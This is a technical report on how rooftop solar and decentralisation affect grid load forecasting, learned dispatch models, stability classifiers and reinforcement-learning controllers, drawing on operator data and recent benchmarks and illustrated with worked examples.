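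The team expected solar information to help Edison's forecasts least, and to help mid-morning forecasts more than afternoon ones. On the coast, low cloud from the ocean often determines morning load, while air conditioning has the most influence in the afternoon. When the team tested three ways of adding solar estimates, San Diego's forecasts improved most. That fits its high ratio, although the team also pointed to its small area and large share of solar.

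Two days in 2017 show the size of the errors on a real grid. Horne and Lopes report in *A year in review of behind the Meter Solar* that clouds and rain were heavier than expected across northern and central California on 6 April. Rooftop output between 08:00 and 15:00 averaged 800 MW less than the day before, and load averaged nearly 500 MW more than CAISO had forecast. On 23 March, morning cloud cleared early and load averaged 330 MW less than forecast. CAISO's errors had the same signs as those in the invented system, although a model with a solar input would also have made errors because the weather forecast was wrong on both days.

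### New England's changed load curve

Solar can also change which hours of the day have the lowest load. In 2018, New England's midday load fell below its overnight level for the first time. *Solar Power Growth in New England* (Fontaine, 2021) reports that by spring 2021, when the region had more than 4,000 MW of behind-the-meter solar, this happened often at weekends and had begun to happen on some weekdays. *System & Market Operations Report* (George, 2026) gives the region's lowest midday load on record as 5,318 MW, on 20 April 2025. That day was Easter Sunday, as in the 2023 example in the first section.

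Operators call the new shape a duck curve, because the midday dip and the steep rise towards sunset resemble a duck's belly and neck. It causes errors in a common forecasting method, in which a forecaster finds a past day with similar weather and adjusts its load. Fontaine lists this among the methods ISO New England blends. A mild, sunny Sunday from three years ago may match tomorrow's weather closely but have the wrong load curve, because there were fewer panels then.

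Fontaine also describes two days on which a wrong sunshine forecast led to a wrong temperature forecast. On one, there was less sun than forecast, so the panels produced less and the air was cooler, and both raised load. On the other, there was more sun than forecast and temperatures averaged 3°F above forecast. It was still too cool for much air conditioning, so load was well below forecast for most of the day. On a hot day, extra sun would increase both solar output and air conditioning, and their effects on load would partly cancel.

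Snow on solar panels can make load forecasts too low even when the sunshine forecast is correct. Nearly two feet of snow fell across New England on 25 January 2026 and covered many panels. George reports that temperatures stayed below freezing for several days, so the snow remained and output stayed low. A model that estimates solar output from sunshine alone would have predicted far more output, and therefore too little load.

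### Batteries and electric vehicles

A home battery can store solar power at midday and release it in the evening, which moves the forecast error to another time of day. Suppose customers in the invented system install batteries that absorb 1,000 MW of solar output on clear middays. Midday load is then 18,000 MW, which matches the average-sunshine model's forecast. In the evening the batteries supply up to 1,000 MW that the model doesn't account for, so the forecast is too high. On a cloudy day the batteries have little to store, and the midday under-forecast of 1,500 MW remains.

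A model fitted before electric vehicles were common will forecast too little load at night if most owners charge overnight, or at midday if they charge from their own solar panels. Monforte and colleagues expected electric vehicles and batteries to make the effect of solar harder to isolate, because owners could choose when to use the power their panels produce.

In New England, home batteries are still too few to have much effect on the regional forecast. The trade publication Utility Dive reports about 111 MW of small behind-the-meter storage there, with another 173 MW expected over ten years, while ISO New England (ISO-NE) counts about 7,500 MW of distributed solar. ISO-NE's *2026 Final DER Forecast* (2026) now includes a separate long-term projection for batteries paired with rooftop solar.

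Local network companies have had to report such equipment to the operator since 2024, according to ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE expands accounting, forecasting of distributed energy resources*. These reports help with planning, but the American Public Power Association (2026) notes that control room staff still cannot see behind-the-meter panels and batteries.

In California, storage charging at midday has already made load peak earlier in the day, according to CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026). This finding covers storage in general, and home batteries may account for little of the shift.

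Forecasters can account for a battery if they know when it will charge. CAISO receives the charging schedule for one behind-the-meter battery of about 100 MW and can include it in the demand forecast (CAISO, *Forecasting Forum*, 2026). Matching that capacity would take 20,000 home batteries of 5 kW each, and collecting a schedule from every household would be much harder.

### Has forecast accuracy got worse?

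Jon Black, ISO New England's load-forecasting manager, writes that forecast accuracy tends to fall as distributed solar grows, but he gives no figures. He makes the claim in *Short-term load forecasting at ISO/RTOs with high penetration distributed PV*, a blog post for ESIG, an industry association.

Horne and Lopes claim that in California, CAISO's daytime forecasts became less accurate over roughly the five years to 2018, while its error outside daylight hours fell. Behind-the-meter capacity grew from under 1,000 MW in early 2012 to 6,265 MW in May 2018.

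The contrast between day and night is useful evidence because a general decline in forecast accuracy would probably have affected both. However, Horne and Lopes worked for Wood Mackenzie, which sells the rooftop solar data they recommend as a remedy.

Percentage error can also exaggerate a decline, even when load is far from zero. The usual version is the mean absolute percentage error,

MAPE = (1/N) Σ |Fₜ − Aₜ| / Aₜ,

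where Fₜ is the forecast, Aₜ the actual load and N the number of forecasts. Solar reduces Aₜ at midday, so the same error in megawatts becomes a larger percentage. CAISO warns readers of its own accuracy charts about this effect. In New England, an error of 200 MW is 1.0% of the peak load of 20,182 MW on 25 January 2026, but 3.8% of the record midday low.

The day-ahead forecast error at CAISO, California's grid operator, has averaged about 2.3% since 1 May 2026, which CAISO describes as within the usual seasonal range. This does not suggest a general collapse in accuracy, but the figure covers all the areas in CAISO's extended day-ahead market, including some outside California. The average can also stay low when midday errors are large. If the error were 6% in four midday hours and 1.5% in the other twenty, the daily average would be 2.25%.

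George gives ISO New England's results for early 2026 on three accuracy measures, each with its own goal:

| Goal | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80% | 1.17% | 1.64% |
| 2.00% | 1.57% | 2.12% |
| 1.80% | 2.00% | 2.66% |

New England's load forecasts met two of their three goals in January and one in February. In February, 58.2% of the errors were also in the same direction, outside the target range of 45% to 55%. These misses are poor evidence about solar because solar output is low in both months and the winter was the region's coldest in 20 years, so a sunny April would be a better test.

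Both operators have changed their methods since the problem appeared. CAISO adopted findings from the Itron study, and ISO New England has included solar in its forecasting models since 2019. The British model that researchers left unchanged from the end of 2018 became less accurate each year, though the pandemic may explain part of the decline. This evidence suggests that rooftop solar makes an unadjusted model less accurate, but it does not show that accuracy must fall at every operator.

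Large new loads can mask the effect of solar at midday, as in the previous section's data-centre example, and CAISO is now studying how to forecast them. It also says its models can become biased low when load rises year after year, because their training data include years with lower load.

### What a forecast error costs

If a forecast is too high, the operator schedules plants it doesn't need. If it is too low, the operator has to find more power at short notice. Prices followed this pattern on two days in 2017. On 6 April, daytime load averaged 700 MW more than buyers had arranged in the day-ahead market, and real-time prices rose above day-ahead prices only during daylight hours. On 23 March, real-time prices fell below zero in the middle of the day.

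Operators also pay for reserves to cover possible forecast errors. Before the Itron study, CAISO scheduled extra reserves because rooftop output was uncertain. The extra reserves consisted of regulation, capacity that automatically adjusts its output to correct small imbalances, and spinning reserve, spare capacity on plants already running.

CAISO now also has an imbalance reserve, which aims to cover 90% of the changes in expected net demand, in each direction, between the day-ahead and real-time forecasts. In California it covered 94% of the downward changes in May 2026, and in June it exceeded the target in both directions. Exceeding the target means holding more reserve than the uncertainty required.

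Monforte and colleagues estimated how much CAISO could have saved with forecasts that took account of solar. They calculated the cost of each hour under the old and the new forecasts as

cost = p₁F₁ + p₂(F₂ − F₁) + r(L − F₂),

where F₁ is the day-ahead forecast, F₂ the forecast two hours ahead and L the actual load. The prices p₁ and p₂ are for energy in the day-ahead and hour-ahead markets, and r is the price of regulation. The estimated savings varied widely from year to year:

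| Period | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $0.1 million |
| 2013 | $7.0 million |
| 2014 | $1.5 million |
| 2015, to early June | $0.6 million |

These sums are small compared with the cost of the electricity. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the saving over the 12 months to May 2015 was $0.7 million on a bill of nearly $1.56 billion, or about 0.04%. In some cases the new forecasts would have raised costs, adding $3.3 million in Edison's coastal zone over the whole period and $1.4 million across all the zones in June 2014.

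The calculation also has a flaw that makes the savings hard to interpret. If both energy prices equal p, the formula reduces to (p − r)F₂ + rL, so whenever energy costs more than regulation, a lower forecast looks cheaper, whether or not it is more accurate. With energy at $40 per MWh and regulation at $9, a forecast that is 100 MW too low appears to save $3,100 an hour. Some of the estimated savings and losses may reflect only how low or high the forecasts were.

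Ordinary forecast errors need not threaten reliability if there is enough spare capacity. ISO New England missed two of its three accuracy goals in February 2026, but George reports surplus capacity throughout the winter and no shortages. A large under-forecast is dangerous when little spare capacity is available. On a cloudy day, the invented system needs 1,500 MW more than its model forecasts. If solar capacity doubles and the operator refits the model without adding a solar input, that error doubles to 3,000 MW.

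## What happens to learned dispatch models outside the conditions they were trained on?

A learned dispatch model is trained to predict the output of a generation-scheduling optimisation without solving it. In simulations, some of these models come within 1% of the correct dispatch under their training conditions. When load and operating limits change, their errors exceed 75% and the dispatches they produce overload lines. A perfect load forecast would not prevent this, because the error arises in the step from load to dispatch. The evidence comes from test networks, not live dispatch.

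### The optimisation and its learned substitute

Engineers call the underlying calculation optimal power flow. Like the real-time dispatch described in the first section, it finds the cheapest set of generator outputs that balances power at every node, or connection point, of the network and keeps every line and generator within its limits. A limit binds when removing it would change the cheapest dispatch.

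The simplified "DC" version treats all voltages as equal and ignores line resistance, which makes the flow on a line proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The full "AC" version also models voltages and reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network and supports the voltage. Its equations are nonlinear, so solvers take longer and may stop at a dispatch that is not the cheapest.

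Researchers train models to predict optimal power flow solutions because predicting is faster than solving. Arowolo and Cremer (2025), in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, note that operators repeat the calculation every 5 to 15 minutes, often in simplified form, and argue that rapid changes in demand from distributed energy resources call for faster solutions. To train a model, researchers run a conventional solver on thousands of load patterns, then fit a neural network to predict the solver's dispatch from the loads.

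Learned dispatch models can be much faster than conventional solvers. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) timed a conventional solver at 14.1 seconds on a 300-node AC network and a plain neural network at 18 ms, including the time to calculate the resulting flows. Arowolo and Cremer report speed-ups of up to 5,000 times. These ratios depend heavily on the solver used for comparison. The solver in *ML-OPF-Bench* took 67 ms on a 30-node network, while the one in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) took 220 ms on a network of only 14 nodes.

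The usual way of generating training data also leaves out much of solar's effect on load. Researchers often take one typical load pattern and vary the load at each node independently. Arowolo and Cremer point out that total load then hardly changes. With 100 equal loads, each with a standard deviation of 10%, the total has a standard deviation of only 10%/√100 = 1%. On a sunny midday, solar lowers measured load at many nodes at once, so the total can fall far outside the range of the training data.

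### A limit that never binds in training

An example network has two nodes. Node 1 has a central plant and 150 MW of demand. Node 2 has a measured load of d MW, which ranged from 40 to 90 MW in the training data. The line between the nodes carries at most 100 MW in either direction.

In every training case the plant supplies both nodes, so its output is 150 + d and the line carries d. The flow never exceeds 90 MW and the line limit never binds. A model fitted to these cases reproduces the solver exactly with the formula

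P = 150 + d.

Customers at node 2 then install solar panels. On a sunny day they use 60 MW and generate 180 MW, so d is −120 MW. The model sets the plant to 30 MW. Supply equals demand, but 120 MW flows towards node 1 and overloads the line by 20 MW. The feasible answer is to curtail 20 MW of solar, which reduces the flow to 100 MW, and to run the plant at 50 MW.

| Measured load at node 2 | Plant output from the model | Flow on the line | Correct plant output |
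|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 240 MW | 90 MW to node 2 | 240 MW |
| 40 MW | 190 MW | 40 MW to node 2 | 190 MW |
| −100 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW to node 1 | 50 MW |
| −120 MW | 30 MW | 120 MW to node 1 | 50 MW, with 20 MW of solar curtailed |

The correct rule is P = 150 + max(d, −100) for any d up to 100 MW. It agrees with the model's formula at every point from 40 to 90 MW, so no amount of data from that range could distinguish the two. The model is still right at −100 MW, 140 MW below anything in its training data, and fails only when the line limit binds.

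This is covariate shift, because the loads have changed while the correct dispatch for each load has not. Checks on cost and power balance would miss the failure. If the plant's power costs $40 per MWh, the model's dispatch costs $1,200 an hour and the correct dispatch costs $2,000, so the dispatch that overloads the line looks 40% cheaper.

### What ML-OPF-Bench measured

Liu and colleagues compared 11 methods for DC optimal power flow and 12 for AC on standard test networks of 30, 118 and 300 nodes. For each network they used 10,000 solved cases for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They then tested the models trained on the 118-node network, without retraining them, on two kinds of shifted data.

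The first shift widened the random variation in load, raising its relative standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.25. The second, called Active Power Increase, came from a public set of test cases. *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2019) describes building these cases by raising demand in proportion across the network until line limits bind. The cases' operating limits also differ from those in the training data.

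The benchmark's error measure is the average error in generator output as a percentage of average output. The results for DC optimal power flow include these:

| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, wider variation | Error, Active Power Increase | Overload of the worst line, Active Power Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% | 146% |
| Network trained with penalties for constraints | 0.364% | 0.791% | 66.399% | 212% |
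| Network trained on optimality conditions | 0.838% | 2.159% | 68.787% | 169% |
| Penalty-trained network plus projection | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% | 0% |

Wider variation roughly doubled the plain network's error, while Active Power Increase raised it about 110-fold. The last column averages the overload of each case's worst line, so the plain network's dispatch typically put about two and a half times the permitted flow on some line. Its dispatch also appeared 29% cheaper than the correct one, for the same reason as in the two-node example.

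Building the laws of physics into training did not prevent the failure. Five methods in the benchmark add constraints or optimality conditions to the quantity minimised in training. Their errors under Active Power Increase ranged from 65% to 69%, and all five overloaded the worst line by more than the plain network did. Liu and colleagues explain that these methods encode the constraints of the training scenario. In the two-node example, a penalty for overloading the line would be zero in every training case, so adding it would not change the fitted formula.

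More training data did not reliably help models stay within limits, even under the conditions they were trained on. When Liu and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 35,000 cases, the plain DC network's error fell from 1.790% to 0.324%, but its average violation of generator limits rose.

Only two methods kept violations low under Active Power Increase, and both ran an optimisation after the prediction. The DC method, projection, finds the dispatch closest to the prediction that satisfies the current limits. In the two-node example, it would change the dispatch from 30 MW of plant output and no curtailment to 50 MW of output and 20 MW of curtailment. On a larger power network, the closest feasible dispatch may not be the cheapest. In the benchmark, the projected dispatch was still 13% away from the correct one and cost 3.8% more. Projection took 7 ms per case, compared with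 less than 0.5 ms for the plain neural network and 420 ms for the conventional solver.

The AC method checks the predicted dispatch and runs a conventional solver if the dispatch breaks a limit. It had no violations under Active Power Increase, while the plain AC network's error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. But it took 600 ms per case, longer than the 433 ms the reference solver needed without a prediction. Even under training conditions, every test case failed the check and went to the solver. The method's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well its neural network predicts. Both methods also received the new operating limits, which the other models did not.

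ML-OPF-Bench tests an increase in load rather than decentralisation. Rooftop solar lowers measured load and can reverse it, and none of the benchmark's scenarios represents that, so its 78% error does not estimate the error that solar growth would cause. The benchmark does show that the mechanism in the two-node example matters on larger networks, where limits that rarely affected the training data can determine the correct dispatch.

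### A test with light load

Afrin and Ardakanian's test is closer to decentralisation because one of its four shifts is light load. They trained three published models on a 14-node network, using only loads within 10% of their normal values, then counted how often each model's dispatch satisfied every operating limit in 1,000 light-load cases. DeepOPF and a physics-informed neural network never did, while FSNet did so in 94.6% of cases. FSNet searches for a feasible solution each time it runs, whereas the other two rely mainly on what they learned in training.

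The test fails any dispatch in which a generator exceeds a limit by more than about 0.1%, so a model can score 0% even if its violations are small. The test grid approximates part of the American grid in 1962, and light load on it is not the same as power flowing back from rooftop solar panels.

An earlier benchmark by the same team had found that adding stressed cases to the training data did not consistently restore feasibility. This time they added a correction step after the prediction:

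1. Calculate the flows and voltages that the predicted settings would produce. This calculation, called power flow, is much quicker than optimal power flow because it does not search for the cheapest settings.
2. Combine all the violations into one number, ψ, which is zero if no limit is broken.
3. Calculate how ψ changes with each setting, and adjust the settings by the amount that would bring ψ to zero if the relation were a straight line.
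4. Repeat until the dispatch is feasible, up to 40 times.

In the two-node example, ψ starts at 20 MW and falls by 1 MW for each megawatt of solar curtailed. The first adjustment therefore curtails 20 MW, and the plant makes up the difference.

With this correction, all three models satisfied every limit in every test case, including the light-load ones. They averaged 64 to 70 ms per case, against 220 ms for the solver. Afrin and Ardakanian do not guarantee that the correction will always find a feasible dispatch, and it ignores cost while searching. They have tested it only on this small network.

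### Changes in network layout

A change to the network can make a learned dispatch model wrong even when loads stay within their training range. Suppose the line in the two-node example consists of two cables, and a fault in one halves the line's limit to 50 MW. If the measured load at node 2 is 70 MW, an ordinary value in the training data, the model still sets the plant to 220 MW and overloads the line by 20 MW. This is concept shift for a model that does not take the line limit as an input, because the correct dispatch for the same load has changed. Operators would have to draw 20 MW from a battery at node 2 or cut off customers there.

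An ordinary neural network takes a fixed list of loads and returns a fixed list of generator outputs, so researchers must rebuild it when a node joins the grid. Graph neural networks avoid this by applying the same learned calculation at every node and passing the results along the power lines, which lets one model run on grids of different sizes. But Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *LUMINA* that learned substitutes for optimal power flow often fail to carry over from one grid layout to another.

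The results for small changes are mixed. Arowolo and Cremer trained a graph neural network only on intact networks, then removed one line or generator. Its dispatch cost was within 3% of the optimum in several of these tests. In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) report more than 99% feasibility with a method designed for changing layouts, on test systems that include the real Korean grid. Both teams tested their own models.

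Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models*, tested three models that other teams had built for many networks. They used LUMINA and GridSFM to predict AC optimal power flow, and GENCO to predict power flow, meaning the flows and voltages that follow from given settings. Adding a line increased the errors of all three more than removing one. The error of a GENCO model trained further on the test network grew up to 5.5-fold when lines were removed and up to 20-fold when a line was added.

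Jolotia and Pareek explain this difference with the matrix B that describes how strongly the lines connect the nodes. Adding a line with strength b changes the original matrix B₀ to

B₊ = B₀ + b a aᵀ,

where a is a vector marking the two nodes that the line joins. Removing a line subtracts a term of the same form. Every outage therefore gives a more weakly connected network than the original, and so does any average of outages. A stronger network lies outside the range that such training data cover. This matters for decentralisation because outages are easy to simulate from an existing network, whereas the new lines that local generation may require are not in its records.

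GridSFM's results also show why a small cost error is poor evidence of a safe dispatch. After a short, heavily loaded line was added, violations of reactive-power limits at the nearest generators rose from 23% to 482% of each generator's permitted range, but the error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%. Arowolo and Cremer's 3% cost gap therefore does not show how well their dispatches respected the limits.

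A learned dispatch model can respond only to changes that affect its inputs. LUMINA's inputs exclude the electrical properties of lines, so its output stayed the same when Jolotia and Pareek lengthened 12 lines of a 118-node network. LUMINA was five times as accurate as DC optimal power flow at the original lengths, but its error was 1.8 times that of the DC method when the lines were six times as long. GridSFM's inputs include line properties, and its dispatch error never exceeded that of the DC method in the lengthening tests.

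Similarity to the training networks did not reliably predict a model's accuracy on new networks. LUMINA's error was 17 times that of the DC method on a network whose size and other measured properties all fell within the range of LUMINA's training networks. In such cases, the models return an answer without an error estimate. GridSFM returned a dispatch for loads so high that no feasible dispatch existed.

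These are transmission-type networks, whereas much of the switching that decentralisation encourages happens in local networks. In *Universal Graph Learning for Power System Reconfigurations*, Wu, Scaglione and colleagues (2025) designed a model for both kinds of network, but tested it on forecasting the network's state and detecting false data, not on dispatch.

### Models that help a solver

A learned model can also supply a starting point, or "warm start", for a conventional solver. The solver still checks every constraint and improves the dispatch step by step. In the two-node example, a solver started at 30 MW would detect the overloaded line and move to 50 MW. Jolotia and Pareek note that in this design the solver provides the convergence guarantee, because it either reaches a solution or reports that it has failed.

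A poor starting point can still waste time or prevent the solver from finishing. Jolotia and Pareek cite a published test on a 10,000-node network in which a solver started from GridSFM's answers never converged. In *Not All Warm Starts Help*, Taheri and Molzahn (2026) tested which combinations of generator outputs and voltages helped as starting points on 19 networks of 5 to 30,000 nodes. They observe that developers of learned warm starts have to choose what to predict before training, without knowing which quantities are safe or useful to supply.

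Another design adds a learned correction to each step of the solver. *Learning to Clear Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets* (Innocenti Uccini, Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) applies it to markets in which customers with their own generation trade electricity directly with each other. In each round, every customer works out their best trades given their neighbours' latest offers, then sends out new offers. The rounds continue until nobody can lower their own costs by changing only their own trades. This can take thousands of rounds, each requiring communication.

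The learned correction in round k is ρᵏuₖ, where uₖ is the output of a neural network and ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The design limits the size of uₖ to some constant C, so all the corrections together can never exceed

C(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = C/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the corrections total at most 10C, and by round 50 the limit on each correction has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original value. The ordinary method then completes the calculation. Innocenti Uccini and colleagues prove that the market reaches an equilibrium whatever the neural network has learned, provided a feasible set of trades exists. Distribution shift can therefore affect the number of rounds but not whether the method converges.

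They tested the method on simulated markets with ten customers, training it on demand and generation levels within 10% of normal. The median number of rounds was:

| Test conditions | Few trading links: ordinary method | Few trading links: with correction | All customers linked: ordinary method | All customers linked: with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels within 10%, as in training | 1,419 | 238 | 2,274 | 1,252 |
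| Levels within 40% | 1,660 | 324 | 2,392 | 1,364 |
| One customer joins or leaves | 1,634 | 299 | 1,517 | 1,392 |

The correction kept most of its benefit when levels varied four times as much as in training. It handled a customer joining or leaving less well in densely linked markets, where it slowed some cases down. It also increased the computing time of each round by 47% to 97%, which cancelled out the saving from fewer rounds in the fully linked market.

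The proof sets no limit on the number of rounds, which matters for a market that must clear every 15 or 30 minutes. The market model limits the size of each trade but has no equations for voltages or flows on the physical network, so an equilibrium could still overload a line.

A solver can enforce only the limits it is given. If a fault cuts the two-node line's limit to 50 MW but the operator's records still list 100 MW, the solver will curtail 20 MW of solar on the sunny day and send 100 MW down the line. This overloads the line by 50 MW, and giving the solver a better starting point would not prevent it.

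## What changes for stability assessment, control and emergency load shedding?

A dispatch can keep every line and generator within its limits and still leave the grid unable to survive the sudden loss of a power station. Survival depends partly on how fast frequency falls, and frequency falls faster when solar panels and batteries replace large rotating machines. A classifier trained on the old grid can then mistake an unstable grid for a stable one. Load-shedding relays contain no learned model, but they can also fail when the grid changes, because engineers assumed that every local circuit draws power. Almost all the evidence on learned models comes from simulation, whereas Australia's system operator has helped change the load-shedding relays on a working grid.

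### Inertia and the fall in frequency

When a power station fails, customers draw more power than the remaining generators produce. At first the inertia of the rotating machines makes up the difference, and they slow down as they give up stored energy. This energy, E, is proportional to the square of the machines' speed and therefore to the square of the frequency, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. If the shortage is ΔP and the normal frequency is f₀, it follows that

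initial rate of fall = ΔP f₀ / (2E).

On a 50 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds (MW s) of energy stored in rotating mass, losing 1,000 MW of generation makes frequency fall at 1,000 × 50 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second. If inverter-based resources, which connect through power electronics, displace half of that mass, the stored energy drops to 100,000 MW s and the same loss makes frequency fall at 0.25 Hz per second.

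The formula holds only at the start, because other power stations soon raise their output. According to Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems*, inertia acts in roughly the first 10 seconds after a fault, and power stations respond automatically at about 2 to 30 seconds. With less inertia, frequency falls further before that response takes effect.

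### Why a classifier can mistake an unstable grid for a stable one

A stability classifier is a model trained to predict whether the grid would survive a given fault. Its advantage over simulation is speed. For the power grid of Yunnan, a province in China, Zhang and colleagues took 1.5 hours to simulate all the anticipated faults for one operating condition, while their learned model took 0.7 seconds.

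Suppose a grid must stay above 49 Hz, and its reserves cover the whole shortage after five seconds but supply nothing before then. Frequency then falls at a roughly constant rate for five seconds:

| Stored energy | Rate of fall after losing 1,000 MW | Lowest frequency | Largest loss the grid can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 MW s | 0.125 Hz per second | 49.375 Hz | 1,600 MW |
| 100,000 MW s | 0.25 Hz per second | 48.75 Hz | 800 MW |

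A classifier trained on the high-inertia grid, with the size of the loss as its input, learns to classify any loss below 1,600 MW as safe. On the low-inertia grid, it still classifies a 1,000 MW loss as safe, although frequency would fall to 48.75 Hz.

This is concept shift. As with solar capacity in a load forecast, adding E to the inputs would not help if E never varied in the training data. The error would also vary with the weather. A classifier that is accurate at night could be wrong at noon on bright, mild days, when solar displaces the most rotating plant.

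Inverters add behaviour that the old data do not contain, whereas halving the inertia only changes a number in a familiar equation. A rotating machine's first response to a fault depends on its mass and speed, but an inverter's depends on its software, which may hold the output steady, change it or disconnect the inverter. Zhang and colleagues report that engineers do not yet fully understand how different inverter controls affect frequency.

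*Operator Learning for Power Systems Simulation* (Schlegel, Taylor and Farrokhabadi, 2025) reports that some of these effects take only 1 to 50 microseconds. Simulating in 50-microsecond steps requires 2,000 times as many steps as simulating in 100-millisecond steps, so detailed training data takes much more computation to produce.

### Tests of stability models under changed conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested how well models classify faults as secure, warning or insecure when the share of renewable generation differs from that in the training data. They simulated faults on a 3,734-node model of the Yunnan grid, trained the classifiers on cases with renewable shares of 45% and 55%, and tested them at 40%, 50% and 60%.

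| Method | Accuracy at trained shares | Accuracy at untrained shares |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified physical model | 93% | 93% |
| Neural network | 97% | 94% |
| Neural network combined with physical knowledge | 98% | 98% |

The plain network's error rate rose from 3% to 6%, even though every renewable share in the test data was within five percentage points of one in the training data. The network was still slightly more accurate than the simplified physical model, but the physical model's accuracy did not depend on the renewable share, provided the operator knew the grid's current inertia. These accuracy figures give a missed danger the same weight as a false alarm.

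To build the combined model, Zhang and colleagues first trained a network on results from the simplified physical model, covering a wider range of conditions than the grid normally experiences. They then refined it with detailed simulations and added a final stage that corrects physically inconsistent answers. The combined model had an average error of 2.55% even when the physical knowledge used to train it was 39% wrong. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) instead adjusts a trained model so that it represents data from the old and new operating conditions in statistically similar ways.

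A more basic gap in the data is the shortage of unstable cases, because working grids rarely become unstable. Schlegel and colleagues trained three kinds of learned simulator to predict how a generator moves after a disturbance. With only stable cases in the training data, all three performed poorly once the disturbance was large enough to make the generator lose synchronism with the grid. When 20% of the training cases were unstable, all three captured the unstable behaviour, although two became less accurate on stable cases. The test system was a single rotating machine connected to an ideal grid, with no inverters, so the results isolate the effect of missing examples but do not measure how large it would be on a real network.

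*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can detect that a new set of operating conditions has become too risky. The study used 12,852 simulated cases from a standard 39-node network and trained models on a mixture in which 5% were unstable. The models then had to raise an alarm if more than 5% of a new batch would be unstable. When every case in the batch was stable, a method based on an ordinary classifier raised a false alarm every time, while the team's own method did so 10% of the time, the rate it was designed for. Both methods detected almost every batch in which 20% of cases were unstable.

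The comparison may underrate the classifier. Its alarm tested for a difference between the new batch and the training data, and a batch with no unstable cases does differ from one with 5%. The team's method also assumes that stable and unstable cases each keep the same characteristics and only their proportions change. Decentralisation could break this assumption, because instability caused by inverters may look different from anything in the old data. Zheng and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because two systems can match on all the training data and still differ in how often they fail under new conditions.

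Neither the single-machine test nor the 39-node test varied the share of inverter-based generation. *LLaTSA* (2026) describes a more relevant design that replaces some rotating generators with wind turbines. It trains on wind shares from 0% to 30% and reserves for testing a 40% share, a network modified to include inverters, and triple equipment failures.

### When the physical simulation is wrong too

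All these tests use simulation results as the correct answers. If the simulation misrepresents rooftop solar, a classifier trained on it will reproduce the mistake and still score well.

*Behaviour of distributed resources during power system disturbances* (2021), by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes rooftop solar systems disconnecting when a fault disturbs the voltage, which older simulations did not represent. Australia has changed its equipment standards, but many of the older systems remain on roofs. AEMO therefore built new models that include the disconnections, and is using them to revise its operating limits with the network companies. The disconnections depend on the type of disturbance. AEMO found low rates of disconnection when frequency fell moderately but stayed above 49.5 Hz.

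This behaviour appears in records from a working grid as well as in models. AEMO's *Final Report* (2021) on the equipment trip at Torrens Island, South Australia, on 12 March 2021 documents unintended disconnection of rooftop solar and estimates how much disconnected in total.

Disconnections add to the shortage. If the low-inertia grid loses a 1,000 MW power station and the same fault disconnects 300 MW of rooftop solar, ΔP is 1,300 MW and frequency initially falls at 0.325 Hz per second instead of 0.25. An operator whose simulation treats customers as passive loads would plan for the slower fall.

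Larger resources can also turn one fault into a bigger shortage. In the British power cut of 9 August 2019, a lightning strike was followed by the loss of generation, including wind turbines, and more than a million customers lost power. The event is relevant because a stability study has to predict how connected equipment will react to a fault, whether or not the study uses a learned model. Zhang and colleagues cite it alongside the South Australian blackout of 2016, in which severe weather led to widespread disconnection of renewable generation and 1.7 million people lost power. Schlegel and colleagues mention the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 as a sign that grids need faster simulation, but do not analyse its causes. Neither the British nor the Iberian event is evidence of a machine-learning failure.

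### Reinforcement-learning controllers

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts on a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its reward. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated grid tasks for testing such controllers, including separate tests for changes in load, operating limits and solar capacity.

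In their transmission task, a controller decides every half-hour which of 54 generators to run on a 118-node network, using British demand data. One controller learned to minimise cost alone. Another also received penalties for overloaded lines and insufficient reserves, which the training procedure adjusted as it went along. The team compared them with two fixed rules, one that switches on the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits, and one that keeps every generator on. After training, they raised demand by 15% in one test and cut line limits by 15% in another:

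| Controller | Daily cost, normal conditions | Overload rate, normal conditions | Overload rate, higher demand | Overload rate, lower line limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, cost only | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 41.2% | 49.3% |
| Learned, with penalties | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Cheapest-first rule | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 16.8% | 33.7% |
| Every generator on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

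The controller trained on cost alone was already unsafe under normal conditions, so changed conditions were not its main problem. The controller trained with penalties never ran short of reserves in the tests, but its overload rate rose 2.6-fold when the line limits fell. Its average daily cost stayed at £3.50 million, which suggests it hardly changed its schedule in response.

The cheapest-first rule did no better. Its overload rate rose 2.7-fold, although it is not fitted to data. Lower limits harm any controller that does not account for them, as they harmed the learned dispatch models in the previous section. Even the "normal" test differed from training, because Pan and colleagues trained on demand from April to December 2025 and tested on demand from January to March 2026.

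The solar test did not expose the controllers to the main problem that more solar would be expected to cause in a local network, which is a rise in voltage when power flows back towards the substation. In this second task, 12 devices (four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads) cooperate on a 141-node local network to reduce losses while keeping voltages within limits. The controllers passed when Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity, but no voltage in the network ever rose above the level at the substation.

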